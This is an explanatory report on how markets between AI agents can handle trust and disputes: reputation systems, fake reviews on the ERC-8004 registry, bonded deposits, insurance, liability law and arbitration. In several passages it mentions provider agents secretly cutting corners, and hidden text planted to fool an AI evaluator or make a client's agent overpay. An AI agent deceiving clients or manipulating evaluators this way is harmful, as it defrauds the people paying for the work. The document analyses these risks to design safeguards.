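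A provider can also cheat, abandon its name and return under a new one. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that when new names are easy to get, a market has to treat newcomers worse than established members, including honest newcomers. To deter a provider from cheating and switching names in the labelling job, a new name has to cost it at least 50/δ dollars. With δ at 0.9, that is about $56, so clients could pay no more than $44 for a new provider's first job, and an honest newcomer would lose $16 on it.

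Many agents will deal with each other only once, so a provider's treatment of one client has to affect its business with others. In CoopEval's games, this kind of reputation supported much less cooperation than repeated dealings between the same agents did, even though every record was true.

### Fake feedback under ERC-8004

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for public records about AI agents, has run on Ethereum since January 2026. It specifies three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes it. The reputation registry stores feedback as a number, with tags for what it measures. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no working version of it on the main networks by May 2026.

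An agent's registered owner isn't allowed to rate it, but can get around this by using a second account. Reviewers don't have to show that they ever hired the agent. The table gives the paper's findings for three blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
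| Reviewers flagged as probable false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing theirs | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers traced each reviewer's account to whoever first funded it and flagged groups that shared a funder. A company that funds accounts for its real customers could produce the same pattern, so some of these reviewers may be genuine. But other evidence also suggests automation. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote all the feedback, an average of 387 records each, and many of the tags look machine-generated. Early reviewers also seem to have rarely reconsidered their feedback. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) covers 980 feedback records from 197 addresses, and nobody had withdrawn any of them.

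The registry's own summary function takes a plain average and accepts numbers far outside the range from 0 to 100. One agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero. If the registry limited ratings to 100, raising an agent with n ratings from an average of m to 90 would take

n(90 − m)/10

perfect ratings, rounded up. The median agent needed only one. The standard warns against averaging everybody's ratings and expects clients to choose which reviewers to count, but the services that would rate the reviewers don't yet exist.

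False reviews can also damage a competitor. Among agents that had other feedback, the flagged reviews raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

For the labelling job, a good record has to be worth about $56 to a provider to stop it from abandoning its name. A provider that can buy a new record for less than a cent has no reason to protect its old one.

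*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends tying each review to a payment and limiting the influence of reviewers who share a funder. Tying reviews to payments would help less than it seems to, because a provider can hire itself from a second account and get back all but a small fee. *AgentValve* (2026) instead limits how much trust a group of accounts can receive from outside, so false identities can't increase the total trust honest agents give the group by vouching for one another. This protects honest agents as long as they are careful about whom they trust, but that caution brings back the difficulty for newcomers.

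### Paying for damage afterwards

An agent can also do harm unrelated to the quality of its work. Suppose the client lets the provider's agent read messages directly from the client's database, and the agent deletes 500 customer records by mistake. Refunding the $100 wouldn't cover the damage.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a contract for such cases. Before the agent acts, its operator locks up a deposit and specifies what the agent may touch, how to repair any damage, what evidence counts and how to calculate the payment. For the database, the payment might be a fixed sum for each lost row and each minute of downtime, up to $1,000. If something goes wrong, the repair comes first, and the contract pays only for what the repair couldn't restore.

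The scheme excludes leaked data, irreversible transfers and damage to reputation, because the parties can't limit or measure these losses in advance. If the agent published the customers' messages, the client would have no claim.

Someone still has to establish what happened, and how the contract settles a claim depends on who signs the evidence. If the company that hosts the database signs a record of the lost rows, or anyone can recompute the loss from public data, the program can calculate the payment, and it pays unless somebody objects within a time limit. If only the operator's own software signs the record, the claim goes to arbitration.

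In simulations with a database, the scheme roughly halved uncompensated losses compared with restricting the agent's permissions and repairing damage locally. An ordinary company holding the deposit under the same payout rule did exactly as well. The blockchain's advantage is that the operator can't simply refuse to pay. When the simulation included inflated claims with nobody to challenge them, losses were about five times those in the normal case.

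Bindschaedler and colleagues also tried the system on three types of real software, but only on their own machines. The operator's software signed all the evidence, so none of it would have qualified for automatic payment. Settling an undisputed claim would cost $167 at the Ethereum fees they assume, which is more than the price of the labelling job. The same steps would cost a few cents at the fees they measured on a test network.

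### Why insurers face the same problem

Insurance could cover losses larger than any deposit a small provider can afford. In 2025, the company Armilla began selling policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, against losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Such policies still require someone to measure how the tool performed.

Some insurance policies avoid the need to assess claims by basing payouts on a public fact. In 2017, the insurer AXA launched Fizzy, which used a smart contract to pay passengers if their flight was more than two hours late. This worked without claims assessors because airports publish arrival times. The same approach wouldn't work for an agent hired to produce 10,000 private labels, because there is no public record of their accuracy.

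Suppose a policy pays the client $100 for a bad file, 5% of files are bad, and an assessor paid $22 an hour spends an hour on each claim. The policy costs the insurer at least $6.10 per job, and the premium to cover that comes out of the client's $10 gain. The insurer can't save money by skipping the assessment, because a client with a good file could then claim $100 as well.

Insuring the provider is even harder. If a policy paid the provider the lost $100 whenever an evaluator rejected the file, the shortcut would earn $90 before the premium whether or not the file passed, while honest work would earn $40. The insurer would have to exclude deliberate shortcuts, which would require finding out whether wrong labels came from the cheap model or from a difficult batch. Proof of which model ran would help more here than in the original contract, where the client cares only about the labels.

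Unlike a single client, an insurer sees claims from thousands of jobs and can charge more to cover providers that cause many of them. A provider's premium would also be harder to manipulate than its ERC-8004 score, because an insurer that believes false reviews loses its own money.

Agents that run on the same model can all fail at once. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulations, a deposit of ten times the maximum payment covered eight simultaneous claims but not sixteen. An insurer of thousands of agents would face the same danger if a faulty model update affected them all.

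### Who is liable

An AI agent can't owe anyone money. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports that software has no legal personality in the United States, so a court has to hold a user, developer, platform operator or other legal person responsible.

The agents' contracts can still be binding. Under the E-SIGN Act of 2000, a US court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because a program helped form it, if the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms.

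UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model commercial laws, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it. Under it, an automated system's action counts as the action of whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties agree otherwise. An unexpected result doesn't by itself release the user from responsibility. But the other party can't rely on an action if that party knew or should have known that the user couldn't reasonably have expected it. A provider that used hidden text to make a client's agent pay $10,000 for a $100 job would probably lose the money under this rule.

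Courts have already ruled on trades made by programs. In 2017, after a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, a trading firm's program sold ether for about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that this broke its contract with the firm. The court rejected Quoine's argument that the trades were void because of a mistake. In assessing that argument, it considered what the firm's programmer had known, since a program has no beliefs of its own.

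In 2024, Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own false statements about fares. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$812, including interest and fees. A small claim can therefore succeed, but this passenger knew whom to sue and had access to a tribunal that handles such cases cheaply online.

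A client dealing with an agent may first have to find out who the other party is. The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* lists four things the parties need to establish in a dispute: who is behind the action, on whose behalf they acted, what the parties agreed, and what authority the agent had. The client in the labelling job would also have to prove that the labels were bad.

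### Suing for $100

Filing a claim this small costs $30 in California. If the client also spends two hours on the case, valued at $22 an hour, the total cost is $74. Winning and collecting would bring in $130, including the filing fee, so the client needs at least a 57% chance of doing both to break even.

A client is much less likely to recover money through the courts if the provider's owner is abroad. The client would have to deliver legal papers there and might need a foreign court to enforce the judgment. The European Union has a simplified procedure for cross-border claims of up to €5,000, but it doesn't help against an owner outside the EU.

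If the client knows only a blockchain address, it has nobody to send court papers to. A marketplace or payment company may know the owner's name, but obtaining it could take another legal process that costs more than $100. A marketplace that checks owners' identities before letting them sell would make the threat of a lawsuit more credible. One client won't pursue a foreign company for $100, but the marketplace could combine 1,000 such complaints into a $100,000 claim.

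### Arbitration for agents

Parties can agree in advance to take disputes to an arbitrator, a private judge whose decisions courts will usually enforce. In June 2026, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and the software company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol, with Google, IBM and Circle among the other founding contributors. The AAA's *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes the protocol as an open standard for finding and verifying the terms of a deal between agents, their consent to it, and the process for resolving disputes.

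Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, in a draft from before the launch, requires only that a company put a small file with a link to its legal terms at a fixed address on its website. The company can also add a fingerprint of the terms and name an arbitration service.

For the labelling job, this could prevent an argument about which version of the terms applied, but it wouldn't show whether the provider had met them. In its *Level 4* section, the draft Legal Context Protocol says that resolving disputes after a failure is uneconomic for large numbers of cheap transactions, and suggests checking the work before or around the time of payment instead.

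Arbitration is more useful for large international deals. The Legal Context Protocol draft points out that AAA awards are enforceable in more than 170 countries under a treaty called the New York Convention. To enforce an award, the winner still has to find the loser or its property.

Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, plans a system for settling disputes over AI agents' work on its Arc blockchain. AI jurors or arbitrators, alongside human arbitrators, would examine the disputed work and decide whether to release the payment. Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, described the project in October 2026 but didn't present it as a working service, according to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026). In November, Circle was still developing identity checks, records of users' instructions and logs of agents' activity for Arc, according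 to EconoTimes' *Circle Launches Managed Payments and Expands AI Agent Marketplace* (2026).

*ADRP* (Stone, 2026), an individual proposal for handling disputes between agents, starts from the principle that a valid cryptographic proof doesn't establish that the provider has satisfied the contract.

### Whether a human arbitrator is worth the cost

A human arbitrator can deal with problems the contract doesn't cover. For example, an arbitrator could decide that a provider should still be paid for 9,700 good labels when the other 300 messages were in Portuguese, or notice hidden text that had led an AI evaluator to approve the file. But at $300 an hour, ten minutes of the arbitrator's time would cost $50, which equals the value the whole job creates.

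AI can reduce this cost. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) already uses it to summarise and analyse some commercial and construction disputes, and a human arbitrator then issues the award. In *AI Arbitrator*, the AAA advertises savings of 35% to 45%. The law firm Akin's *International Arbitration* reports that a typical small case decided on documents alone takes 60 to 75 days, and that the AAA expects the tool to shorten this to 30 to 45 days. That would be a big improvement for a construction company, but it is still a long time to resolve a dispute over labelling the messages, which took the agent an afternoon.

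Removing the human from arbitration would save more, but courts might not enforce the result. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) describes unresolved questions about how much automation US federal arbitration law permits. In Canada, an arbitral award has been overturned for relying too heavily on AI, according to Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*.

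A marketplace could let AI make the first decision and allow either side to appeal to a human, with the loser paying the fee. If an appeal costs $300 and $100 is at stake, a party should appeal only if it has at least a 75% chance of winning. This threshold discourages frivolous appeals, but it also deters an honest provider with a 70% chance of winning. For a $10,000 job, the threshold falls to about 3%. Anonymous parties would have to deposit the $300 before appealing, because the loser could otherwise disappear without paying.

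For $100 jobs, the marketplace might get more from its arbitrators by having them audit one job in 1,000, chosen at random, at an average cost of 30 cents per job. If an arbitrator finds a trick that fools the AI evaluator, the marketplace can fix the evaluator before more providers use it. But the audits will rarely help a provider that wrongly loses its $100, because each job has only a one in 1,000 chance of being audited.
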